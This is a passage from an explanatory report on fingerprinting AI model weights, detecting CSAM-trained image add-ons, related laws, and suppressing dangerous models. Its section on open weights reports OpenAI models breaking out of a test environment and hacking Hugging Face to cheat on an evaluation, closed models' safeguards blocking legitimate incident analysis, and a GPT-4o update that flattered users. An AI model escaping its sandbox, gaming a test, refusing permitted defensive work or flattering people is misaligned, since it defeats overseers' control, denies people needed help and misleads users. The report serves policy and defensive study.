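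Nobody has shown that the Western lists contain ordinary political speech, although outsiders cannot inspect them properly. The documented change is in how thoroughly files are checked before they are listed. Three people review each file on NCMEC's own list, a company can add a terrorist video under its shared criteria, and StopNCII accepts a hash on the submitter's word. As matching has spread to content whose legality depends on context or consent, more of the responsibility for preventing wrongful removals has passed to the platforms that receive the lists.

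## Can a known AI model be recognised after its weights have been changed?

People often change AI models before sharing them, by training them further, shrinking them or mixing them with others. A cryptographic hash of the original recognises none of these derivatives. Researchers have therefore developed weight fingerprints, compact summaries of a model's weights that stay similar across its derivatives, much as a perceptual hash stays similar across copies of a photograph. In small tests the best fingerprints recognise nearly every ordinary derivative, but they cannot recognise a new model that merely learned from the original's answers.

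### What people do to weights

A language model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, and changing one bit of that file gives it a new cryptographic hash. So does renaming an entry in the file's header, even if the model behaves exactly as before. Checking uploads against a list of cryptographic hashes would still detect unaltered copies of the original file, at almost no cost and with practically no false matches, but it would miss versions produced by five common operations.

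| Operation | What it does to the weights | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new examples, which moves many weights slightly | Teaching it a subject, a language or a style |
| Quantization | Rounds each weight so that it needs fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16 | Running the model on a smaller computer |
| Format conversion | Rewrites the file for other software, sometimes in a different order | Using the model in another program |
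| Merging | Combines the weights of several models, often as a weighted average | Combining their skills |
| Pruning | Removes individual weights, or whole rows or layers of them | Making the model smaller and faster |

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had 3.27 million of them in November 2026 (Ritch, *Spanner*, 2026). Uploaders can name the model they started from, but nobody checks what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which more than 60 per cent of the site's models had no documented parent.

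### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest fingerprint treats the weights of two models as long lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists agree. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖),

where ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table compares six invented weights with a fine-tuned version, a version rounded to multiples of 0.25, and an unrelated model.

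| | Weights | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31, −0.52, 0.08, 0.77, −0.15, −0.40 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.32, −0.51, 0.08, 0.76, −0.16, −0.40 | 0.9998 |
| Rounded | 0.25, −0.50, 0, 0.75, −0.25, −0.50 | 0.987 |
| Unrelated | −0.44, 0.12, 0.65, 0.20, 0.38, −0.29 | 0.07 |

Rounding changed all six weights but hardly affected the overall pattern. Six weights are too few for a real test, because two unrelated lists of that length can easily have a similarity of 0.4 by chance. Chance similarities shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of weights, so with half a million weights they are typically around 0.001.

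Direct comparison becomes less reliable the longer someone trains the derivative. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with models that started from its weights. The similarity was 0.999 after further training on 370 million tokens (words or parts of words), 0.93 after 13 billion and 0.51 after 700 billion. Heavily pruned versions of Llama-2-7B scored 0.02 or 0.03, about the same as unrelated models, because removing rows and columns leaves weights that no longer line up with the original's.

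### Fingerprints for heavier changes

A language model processes text through layers, each containing grids of weights called matrices. Some fingerprints record one number for each matrix, such as how widely its weights spread around their average. These numbers form a curve when plotted from the first layer to the last. Further training can alter millions of weights while leaving their spread almost unchanged, so the curve keeps its shape.

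In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI used such curves to suggest that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied the claim. The figure is hard to interpret on its own, since even unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, and with so few numbers per model, two curves can look alike by chance.

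Singular values give a more detailed summary. Multiplying by a matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, and the singular values measure by how much. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build a fingerprint called GhostSpec. It draws on earlier evidence that the largest values reflect what a model learned in its original training, while fine-tuning mainly affects the smallest. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values. GhostSpec compares the same number of the largest values from each matrix, so the matrices can differ in size. It can also compare models of different depths by finding the best pairing between their layers. GhostSpec's closest matches for Pangu were Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of it, but Wang and colleagues said that confirming the connection would take more evidence.

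Investigators can also run both models on the same texts and compare their activations, the numbers that each layer computes. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, needed only ten text samples to do this. The comparison still works well after long retraining because the derivative processes text in much the same way as the original. But unrelated models may process it similarly too, since their developers train them on similar text for similar tasks. When Tang and colleagues tested an earlier activation method called REEF on 672 pairs of unrelated models, it wrongly matched every pair.

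Their own method, TrFP, measures how much each layer changes the activations it receives:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖,

where *h* is the list of activations entering the layer and *h′* the list leaving it. The fingerprint combines this with two related measurements. It correctly classified all 672 unrelated pairs and all 98 related ones.

The next table shows how the three approaches performed on derivatives of Llama-2-7B. The direct comparisons and TrFP scores come from Tang and colleagues, and the singular-value scores from Wang and colleagues. Each column has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a column.

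| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Direct comparison | Singular values | Activations (TrFP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, lightly fine-tuned | 0.999 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Llemma, trained on 700 billion more tokens | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, pruned and retrained | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated models | 0.03 on average | 0.00 and 0.50 in two examples | 0.25 on average |

Across 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec scored 0.987 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false matches. This slightly overstates its performance, because Wang and colleagues chose the match threshold that worked best on those same pairs.

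### modelDNA, a working tool

In July 2026 Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA, a free program that combines sampled weights, per-layer statistics, singular values and some smaller lists of numbers that models contain. It does not need a powerful computer or the whole file. For a model on Hugging Face, it works as follows:

1. It reads the file's header, which records the position of every matrix.
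2. It selects 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix, about half a million in all. A fixed rule chooses the positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so they are the same in any two models of the same shape.
3. It downloads only what it needs, between 100 and 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, in about two minutes.
4. It reduces the data to a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes and compares that with the fingerprints of 37 reference models.
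5. It converts the similarities into a probability of descent. A probability of at least 0.90 counts as a match, and the program withholds judgement between 0.50 and 0.90.

In one test, modelDNA read 149 megabytes of a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a French company's open-weight model. The sampled weights had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. The software that converts Llama-type models to a popular format for home computers reorders some rows, so modelDNA had to undo the reordering to compare the right weights. At 4 bits or fewer, it cannot reliably distinguish a rounded copy from a lightly fine-tuned one, but it can still identify the parent model.

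The main benchmark used models whose developers had documented their origins. modelDNA compared each model with eight possible parents and identified the correct parent for all 13 models that counted towards the score. It produced no false matches among 107 pairs of unrelated models. The lowest probability it gave a true parent was 0.94, and the highest it gave an unrelated model was 0.66, which is in the range it reports as inconclusive.

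This is a very small test. A false-match rate as high as 2.8 per cent could plausibly have produced no errors in 107 independent pairs, and these pairs are not independent, because the same models recur. At that rate, comparing one banned model with a million unrelated ones would produce 28,000 false matches. Similarly, a method that misses about a fifth of parents in the long run could plausibly have found all 13 in this test. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that the benchmark falls well short of the 300 pairs they had planned.

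They left two other models out of the score because they expected modelDNA to abstain. The first was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. modelDNA reported the mismatch in the number of layers and named no parent. This is a limit of modelDNA more than of fingerprinting in general, since GhostSpec gave an expanded version of Mistral-7B a score of 0.98. The second was a copy in a compressed format that modelDNA cannot fully read, though it still ranked the true parent first.

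### Reading the recipe of a merged model

modelDNA can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Suppose that one weight is 0.52 in the first parent, 0.46 in the second and 0.502 in the merged model. If the merge was a weighted average, the first parent's share *a* must satisfy

0.52*a* + 0.46(1 − *a*) = 0.502,

which gives *a* = 0.7. Real merges are noisier, so the program finds the shares that best fit all the sampled weights. The parents usually descend from a common base model and are therefore almost identical, which would make a naive calculation unstable. modelDNA subtracts the base first and works with the differences that fine-tuning introduced.

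The creator of Monarch-7B, a merged model, published its recipe as 36, 34 and 30 per cent of three parents. modelDNA estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 per cent from the fingerprints alone, but labelled the result ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added random noise. The program also needs a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave it another model's grandparents but not its parent, it assigned one grandparent a share of 44 per cent, which reflected shared ancestry rather than the proportions of a merge.

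### Larger tests

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that matches the corresponding parts of two models, then compares their matrices. It separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones without error, even when developers had trained the derived model on up to 5.5 trillion more tokens. Each comparison took less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Ritch then ran his method, Spanner, on the same 150 pairs. It caught 96.7 per cent of the related pairs at a setting that allowed 1 per cent false matches. He noticed that one of the two pairs it missed was probably an error in the hand-assembled benchmark, because the derivative's documentation names a different parent.

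Spanner describes each layer by how that layer relates the tokens in both models' vocabularies, so it can compare models of different sizes and designs. It gives a distance from 0 for equivalent models to about 1.571 for completely unrelated ones.

| Pair of models | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.020 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.258 |
| Original and 3-bit copy | 0.528 |
| Parent and fine-tuned model (median of 59) | 0.141 |
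| Parent and merged model (median of 32) | 0.146 |
| Parent and model after long further training (median of 9) | 1.441 |
| Teacher and distilled student (median of 4) | 1.568 |
| Unrelated models from different companies (median of 2,625) | 1.568 |

Spanner is cheap enough to use on a large scale. Ritch estimates that, excluding download time, Spanner would take about 17 hours to compare 1,000 models of 8 billion weights with one another and would cost $30, compared with $3,704 for AWM. Hugging Face had about 442,000 text-generating models in November 2026. At three cents each, fingerprinting them all would cost roughly $13,000, though many are smaller than 8 billion weights and some are much larger.

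Ritch used Spanner to check 101 parent labels on the site. Spanner's results contradicted two outright and showed a closer relative than the named parent for several others. He concluded only that he could not verify the labels, not that they were wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether a fingerprint should match models that a company trained separately using similar methods. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) studied more than 110 pairs of models and criticised AWM for treating such models as unrelated. Their own method uses singular values to detect the relationship. That helps trace who built a model, but AWM's behaviour is preferable for suppressing a particular file. Matching two separately trained models from one company would be like matching two different photographs because the same person took them, since the models share no weights.

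### Distillation leaves no weights to find

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The student can acquire many of the teacher's abilities without its weights, which is why Spanner found student and teacher as far apart as unrelated models. A weight fingerprint can still link the student to the model whose weights it started from, and the median distance between the student and that starting model was 0.478. This link probably explains why *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports stable similarity after "distillation-related modifications".

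A distilled model is the counterpart of new material in image matching. It may do the same harm as a listed model, but it is not a copy of one. Its behaviour may still reveal the teacher, and Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a test that compares the student with an earlier version of itself. For a text *y* that a possible teacher has written, the score is

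f = ℓ_R(*y*) − ℓ_S(*y*),

where ℓ measures how improbable the text is under a model, *S* is the student and *R* the earlier version. Suppose that one candidate's text scores 1.4 under the earlier version and 0.9 under the student, while another's scores 0.9 and 0.8. The second text is more probable under the student, but it was already probable before. The first has become much more probable, so its author is the likelier teacher.

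In controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher for all 19 students from a list of four candidates. Without an earlier version of the student, the same probability measure was right at most 29 per cent of the time. The method needs a suitable earlier version and a list of candidate teachers, and the researchers tested it only on students with a single teacher.

*Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detecting 96 to 100 per cent of distilled models, which are trained on another model's output, when that output was text carrying a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern). At the test's significance level of 5 per cent, about one in 20 models not trained on the watermarked text could also be flagged. The test cannot detect models distilled from text without a watermark.

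### How fingerprinting compares with image hashing

*Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (Yang and Chen, 2025) describes the method closest to a perceptual hash. It is designed for image-recognition networks, and it reduces the weights to a short binary code and applies a match threshold. Fingerprints for language models are larger and more varied, but they involve the same trade-off between missing derivatives and wrongly matching unrelated models.

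| | PhotoDNA | Weight fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the code | 144 bytes | From under 0.3 megabytes (TrFP) to about 1.5 megabytes (modelDNA) |
| Changes it usually tolerates | Compression and resizing | Fine-tuning, quantization and merging |
| Changes that cause trouble | Cropping | Heavy pruning, extra layers and very long training, depending on the method |
| What it cannot match | A new photograph of the same scene | A distilled model that shares no weights with its teacher |
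| Scale of tests for false matches | Billions of pairs | At most a few thousand pairs |
| What a correct match establishes | The file is a copy of a listed picture | The model shares ancestry with a listed model |

The tests differ even more in the error rates they allow than in their scale. Fingerprinting studies commonly report how many derivatives a method finds when it is set to wrongly match 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set a target of one error in 50 billion for image hashing. A fingerprint match would therefore need to be checked by a different method or by a person. modelDNA is designed to avoid false accusations of copying, even if it misses more derivatives as a result. That suits disputes over plagiarism, but someone trying to stop a dangerous model from spreading might accept more false matches in order to miss fewer derivatives.

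Published attacks have defeated some fingerprints that researchers had thought robust, and Ritch did not test Spanner against anyone trying to hide a model's origin. The studies of ancestry also mostly cover language models, so their results may not apply to the image generators that people use to make CSAM.

Fingerprinting requires access to the weights, or at least to the activations. A website that hosts model files has this access. An outsider who can only send questions to an online service does not, and can only compare the models' answers, which is less effective. When Ritch allowed 1 per cent false matches, PhyloLM, which compares answers, found 66 per cent of parent and child pairs, while Spanner found 99 per cent.

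A match between models is also weaker evidence of harm than a match between images. A resized copy of an abuse image is still an abuse image, but a modified copy of a dangerous model may have lost the ability that made the original dangerous. If the listed model was fine-tuned from a popular lawful one, it will also closely resemble thousands of harmless models fine-tuned from the same model.

Judging by Ritch's distances, that last case would be difficult. Suppose a harmful model and a harmless one are both typical fine-tunes, each at a distance of 0.141 from their shared parent. For small, independent changes the squares of the distances roughly add up, so the two models are about √(0.141² + 0.141²) = 0.20 apart. A 4-bit copy of the harmful model is 0.258 from the original, so any threshold loose enough to catch the copy would also catch the harmless model. It would be better to compare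 the copy with the parent as well, from which it should be about √(0.141² + 0.258²) = 0.29 away, and match it to whichever of the two is closer. But that margin is narrow, and further fine-tuning or coarser rounding would narrow it more.

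## Have laws and platforms already tried to suppress particular AI models?

Lawmakers and platforms have already tried to suppress image generators adapted to produce CSAM. Britain has passed a law against possessing one, some hosting sites remove them, and at least one shared list of model hashes exists. Adapted models still circulate on hidden forums, and there are no figures for how much harder the removals have made them to find.

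### What there is to suppress

An image generator turns a written description into a picture, and several companies have released the weights of theirs for anyone to download. Retraining a whole model takes expensive hardware. Most people who adapt one use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and stores a correction in a separate file. In symbols, a matrix *W* in the original model becomes

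*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the correction takes only 32,000 numbers. The resulting add-on file may be just a few megabytes, and a user loads it alongside the base model.

Add-ons have many ordinary uses, such as teaching a model a painting style. According to Europol's *law enforcement operational experience regarding AI models/systems for the generation of CSAM* (2026), offenders train some on existing abuse images and others on pictures of a particular child, who may be a celebrity or someone the offender knows. Because the base models have so many lawful uses, efforts at suppression have focused on the adapted versions and the add-ons.

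### What the laws cover

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* comes closest to treating a model like an abuse image. The act makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" CSAM, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes electronic information, so a weights file counts. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the file was, or if somebody sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

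The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but this offence did not take effect then. In England and Wales it starts on a day the Secretary of State appoints, and the official text still marked it as not in force in late August. *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force*, a summary by the law firm DWF, lists "image generators", but under intimate image abuse, so it probably means a separate offence covering tools that make fake nude pictures. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), covers that separate offence.

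The words "for use for creating" make a model's purpose important. A general image generator that somebody could misuse probably falls outside the offence, while an add-on trained on CSAM clearly falls within it. An add-on that has an innocent use, but which offenders combine with other files, is a harder case because the offence also covers things made to "facilitate" the creation of CSAM.

A hosting site commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. This resembles the American rule on abuse images, under which a provider must act on what it finds but does not have to search. The Act also gives sites no incentive to search, since a site that never checks its files is less likely to learn of one it must remove.

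Anyone compiling a list of such models would have to possess them. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to let relevant organisations hold these generators for purposes such as testing.

An Australian industry standard places duties on platforms that distribute AI models, but does not make it a crime to keep a model. The standard covers a broad class of websites and apps and has applied since December 2024. Platforms that distribute models must forbid users from misusing the service for child sexual exploitation material and enforce that ban when they learn of a breach. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. In November 2025 the regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service in response to eSafety's concerns.

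The EU's 2026 agreement on child sexual abuse offences concerns a directive, which requires member states to change their criminal laws but cannot itself make anyone criminally liable. It therefore affects owners, distributors and hosts only through national legislation. In its negotiating position of June 2025, the European Parliament had asked for a ban on AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for these offences, a test of purpose much like the British one.

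Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could end all use of a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would reach only the developer's own copy of an open-weight model. An add-on of a few megabytes would almost certainly not count as a general-purpose model.

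| | Possession | Distribution | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offence | Yes | Yes | Only if the host knows and fails to remove the file promptly |
| Australian standard | No | Through the rules that sites must impose on uploaders | Yes |
| EU directive on child sexual abuse | Only through national laws | Only through national laws | Only through national laws |
| AI Act's recall power | No | Yes, by the model's developer | Not directly |

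### What hosting sites remove

The main voluntary effort is Safety by Design, a set of commitments that Thorn developed with All Tech Is Human, another American non-profit. Participating companies promise to consider child safety when they develop, release and maintain AI models. One commitment is to remove models built to produce CSAM from their platforms and search results. Thorn's first annual progress report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), lists eleven participants, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, but not Hugging Face. The companies supplied the report's figures, and Thorn did not audit them.

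Civitai, a site for sharing image models, has the most substantial results. When users report a model and the site verifies the problem, it removes the model and adds its hash to an internal list. It blocks later uploads that match and checks its existing collection every day. Between joining the commitments and the 2025 report, Civitai removed 258 models optimised to produce CSAM and blocked 380 attempts to upload such models. That is about 1.5 blocked attempts for each model removed, so people evidently try to upload known models again, as they do with known images.

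A second count in the report covers models that were merely capable of producing such material. Civitai took down 282 of these and later allowed 15 back with safeguards. The two counts may overlap.

Thorn maintains a shared list of hashes of models verified as optimised for making CSAM. Invoke, a company that makes image-generation software, uses the list to block uploads but has never had a match on its online service. That could mean that people with such models avoid online services, that the list is short, or that the copies in circulation have changed enough not to match, which would be easy if the list uses cryptographic hashes rather than weight fingerprints.

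Invoke also applies the list in the free version of its software, which people run on their own computers. This is client-side scanning for models, and it has attracted far less controversy than Apple's plan for photographs. The check is easier to avoid, since the program's code is open and people can choose other software. Invoke receives no data from these copies, so it cannot tell whether the check has ever blocked anything.

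Civitai's removals depend on people noticing and reporting models. At the time of the report, the site did not assess whether new uploads could produce CSAM, and it said it had not assessed the models it already hosted because it lacked automated tools. Its users train hundreds of thousands of add-ons in a single month. The 258 removals could therefore mean that illegal models are rare on the site or that it finds few of them.

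### Testing a model without making an image

In the United States and several other countries, even a safety team cannot legally test whether an image generator can make CSAM by prompting it to produce an image. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a method called Gaussian probing that avoids producing an image.

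Image generators of this kind start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. Gaussian probing uses the early part of that machinery without the result:

1. It loads the add-on into its base model.
2. It feeds in random noise, with no written description.
3. At each step it records the activations in one or more inner layers.
4. It averages these over all the steps and all the samples of noise.
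5. A classifier, trained on add-ons of known content, compares the averages with those of earlier examples.

In symbols, the summary of an add-on is

Φ = (1/*mT*) Σⱼ Σₜ *H*ₜ(νⱼ),

where νⱼ is one of *m* samples of noise, *T* is the number of steps and *H*ₜ(νⱼ) is the list of activations at step *t*. The program never converts the final state into a picture. The idea is that an add-on trained on abuse imagery shifts the model's activations in a characteristic direction even when nobody has asked for anything.

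The researchers first tested the method on legal material, training 1,000 add-ons on adult pornography and 1,000 on ordinary pictures. They compared it with a simpler classifier that reads the weights directly. The classifier sometimes scored higher, but it could also distinguish add-ons trained on two different collections of ordinary pictures, so it was partly detecting the source of the training data.

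That weakness mattered when they tried a simple manipulation that leaves an add-on's behaviour unchanged. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pornographic add-on scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The manipulation reduced the simpler classifier's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

For the main test, authorised organisations gave the team access to 126 add-ons specialised for CSAM, though the team did not hold the files. The team mixed these with around 1,000 ordinary and pornographic add-ons from Civitai, and Gaussian probing identified all 126.

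| Base model | CSAM add-ons | Found | Miss rate still compatible with that result | Ordinary add-ons wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (860 million weights) | 18 | 18 | Up to 15% | Under 1% |
| Middle | 34 | 34 | Up to 8% | Under 1% |
| Largest (12 billion weights) | 74 | 74 | Up to 4% | 4.2% |

The fourth column allows for the small samples. A method that misses a share *p* of add-ons finds all *n* in a sample with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the column gives the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the add-ons are independent, which they may not be if a few people made many of them. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the method can separate the groups, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

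The largest model may have had a higher rate of false flags because the team, for computing and security reasons, used only four samples of noise for it, compared with 512 for the other two. The method also flagged roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the pornographic add-ons as CSAM. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody knows exactly what the uploaders had used for training.

A large site would still have many flags to check. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, surveyed 63,288 add-ons on one hosting platform. About 43,000 of these were for the same family of models as the largest one in the table. If all of those were harmless, a false-flag rate of 4.2 per cent would produce about 1,800 wrong flags.

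Flagged add-ons would be harder to check than matched photographs, because a reviewer often cannot lawfully generate a picture to test whether the flag is correct. The description on the site is a poor substitute, because uploaders can write whatever they like and only 21 per cent of the add-ons in the survey came with detailed training records. Britain's power to authorise testing could help if ministers extend it to the people who review flags.

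Gaussian probing only tests whether somebody used CSAM to train a particular add-on, so it does not cover a harmful ability that appears only when a user combines several files. It complements a list of confirmed models, much as classifiers complement lists of known images.

Africa and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute found a signal that takes less computation. They compute the main direction in which each add-on pushes the base model's activations, using only the numbers in the add-on's file, so they need no graphics card and never run the model. They trained 300 harmless add-ons on computer-generated faces of children, young people and adults, and their classifier told the three groups apart with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Their classifier also made no confident mistakes on 627 add-ons unrelated to age.

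The institute's researchers then hid the age of the faces behind a secret trigger word, so the add-on looked innocent in ordinary use. The score fell to 0.83 overall but stayed at 0.96 for children. These are good results, but an add-on that draws children is usually legal, and a hosting site needs to find the ones that combine children with sexual content. The researchers did not test whether their method could do that.

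### What still circulates

In a note written for national officials in March 2026, before either detection method was public, Europol described users of hidden forums freely sharing adapted models, add-ons and instructions for using them. One forum devoted to AI-generated abuse imagery had more than 165,000 registered accounts, though one person can hold several. A group led by INTERPOL counted hundreds of add-ons and models that forum users had mentioned. Technically skilled users improve and reshare the files, and advise others to run everything on their own computers.

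Nearly all of this happens outside a hosting site's control. The base models also remain lawful and easy to obtain, so a person who cannot find a banned add-on may be able to make another. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Removals may still be useful. Europol also reports that people who run these models usually start in mainstream AI developer communities, including Civitai and Hugging Face. If beginners no longer come across models made for abuse there, some may never look for one. With the files removed, a respectable site also no longer provides them with fast downloads and a public audience.

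How often either happens is unknown. Civitai's figures don't include how many people downloaded the 258 models before it removed them, or how many of the 380 blocked uploads later appeared elsewhere. The number of models on hidden forums is also a poor measure, because it would rise if offenders moved there from ordinary sites or if they made more models. Police could start to separate these explanations by checking seized computers against Thorn's list. Finding a listed model would show that a copy had survived the model's removal, and the file's date might show whether the owner got it before or after the sites began to block it.

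## Could a similar regime suppress a dangerous AI model?

Governments and companies could adopt much of the CSAM regime to suppress a dangerous AI model. The model would become harder to find and more expensive to run, but some copies would almost certainly survive. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm those copies can do.

Suppose testers conclude that an AI model is too dangerous to leave in use. It might be an open-weight model, which anyone may download, or a private model whose weights have leaked.

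### Can anyone undo a release?

A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model abruptly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

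Both critics and defenders of open release accept that nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer, and see "no reliable way" to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Their example is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with more than 3 million downloads a month. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively, OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b.

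The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* agrees that a developer cannot roll back a release, but says that halting downloads can still slow the spread. It also suggests replacing the withdrawn model with a safer version, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. Replacement has no counterpart in CSAM matching, because there is no lawful demand for a substitute to satisfy.

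Defenders of open release also acknowledge that released weights are hard to control. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which describes modified versions of released weights as "difficult to trace or reverse". OpenAI and Google signed a few days later (Masnick, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, although it also opposes a blanket ban (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026).

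One of the signatories' arguments against prohibition is that people who defend computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. An incident that same month supports this argument. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how some OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. This is a good reason not to ban open weights in general, but a weaker reason not to suppress one unusually dangerous model. The signatories themselves ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

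The two sides also agree that tracing is difficult, but the tools have improved. The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing a model to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though people can evade it with some effort. It expects the main barrier to be getting model-sharing sites to integrate the tools. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues named four gaps in the existing methods: merged models, models of different designs, measuring how much each parent model contributed, and deliberate attempts to hide a model's origin. Later tools such as modelDNA and Spanner have narrowed the first three.

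### The regime, part by part

| Part of the regime | For CSAM | For a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| A body that lists files | The IWF, NCMEC and others | No general one, though government testers could advise it |
| A reliable match | Perceptual hashes | Weight fingerprints, for copies and ordinary derivatives |
| Scanning by intermediaries | Dozens of providers use shared lists | Possible at a few large hosting sites and cloud companies |
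| A duty to report | In the United States, Britain and some other countries | None, and most people reported would be innocent |
| A ban on possession | In most countries | A British offence, not yet in force in August 2026, for models made to create CSAM |
| Agreement among states | Wide, with gaps | Very little |

Deciding which models to list would be harder than deciding which images to list, because a model's danger is not visible in the file. It depends on what people can make the model do after modifying it, so testers have to modify it too. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models, only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published tests of this kind. A model's danger can also change over time, unlike the status of a confirmed abuse image. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous once people have fixed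 the flaws it can find. A list of models would therefore need a way to remove entries.

In the United States, even the testing that should come before a listing is incomplete. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He wants the review to cover them and to lead to a ban on any model that fails.

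Intermediaries could start with models whose names show that their safeguards were removed, since finding these doesn't require a weight fingerprint. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that a simple search of Hugging Face turned up about 7,000 models whose makers had deliberately trained away the safeguards. Those models were online because the site allowed them or had not acted, so a shared list would change little unless sites also agreed to remove the models on it.

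A duty to report would help the police much less with model weights than it does with CSAM. Someone who uploads a known abuse image has probably committed a crime and may be abusing a child, whereas someone who downloaded a model before it was banned is most likely a programmer or a student. People are downloading gpt-oss-120b alone at a rate of 36 million times a year, while the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025. Many of those downloads are probably automatic repeats by the same users, but investigators would still have far too many names. Reports of attempts to upload the model after a ban would be fewer and more informative.

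A ban on possession would face constitutional objections in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, doubts that even a ban on downloading would be lawful. She points out that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. One law gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems. Such an order can succeed completely because the government controls all the computers concerned.

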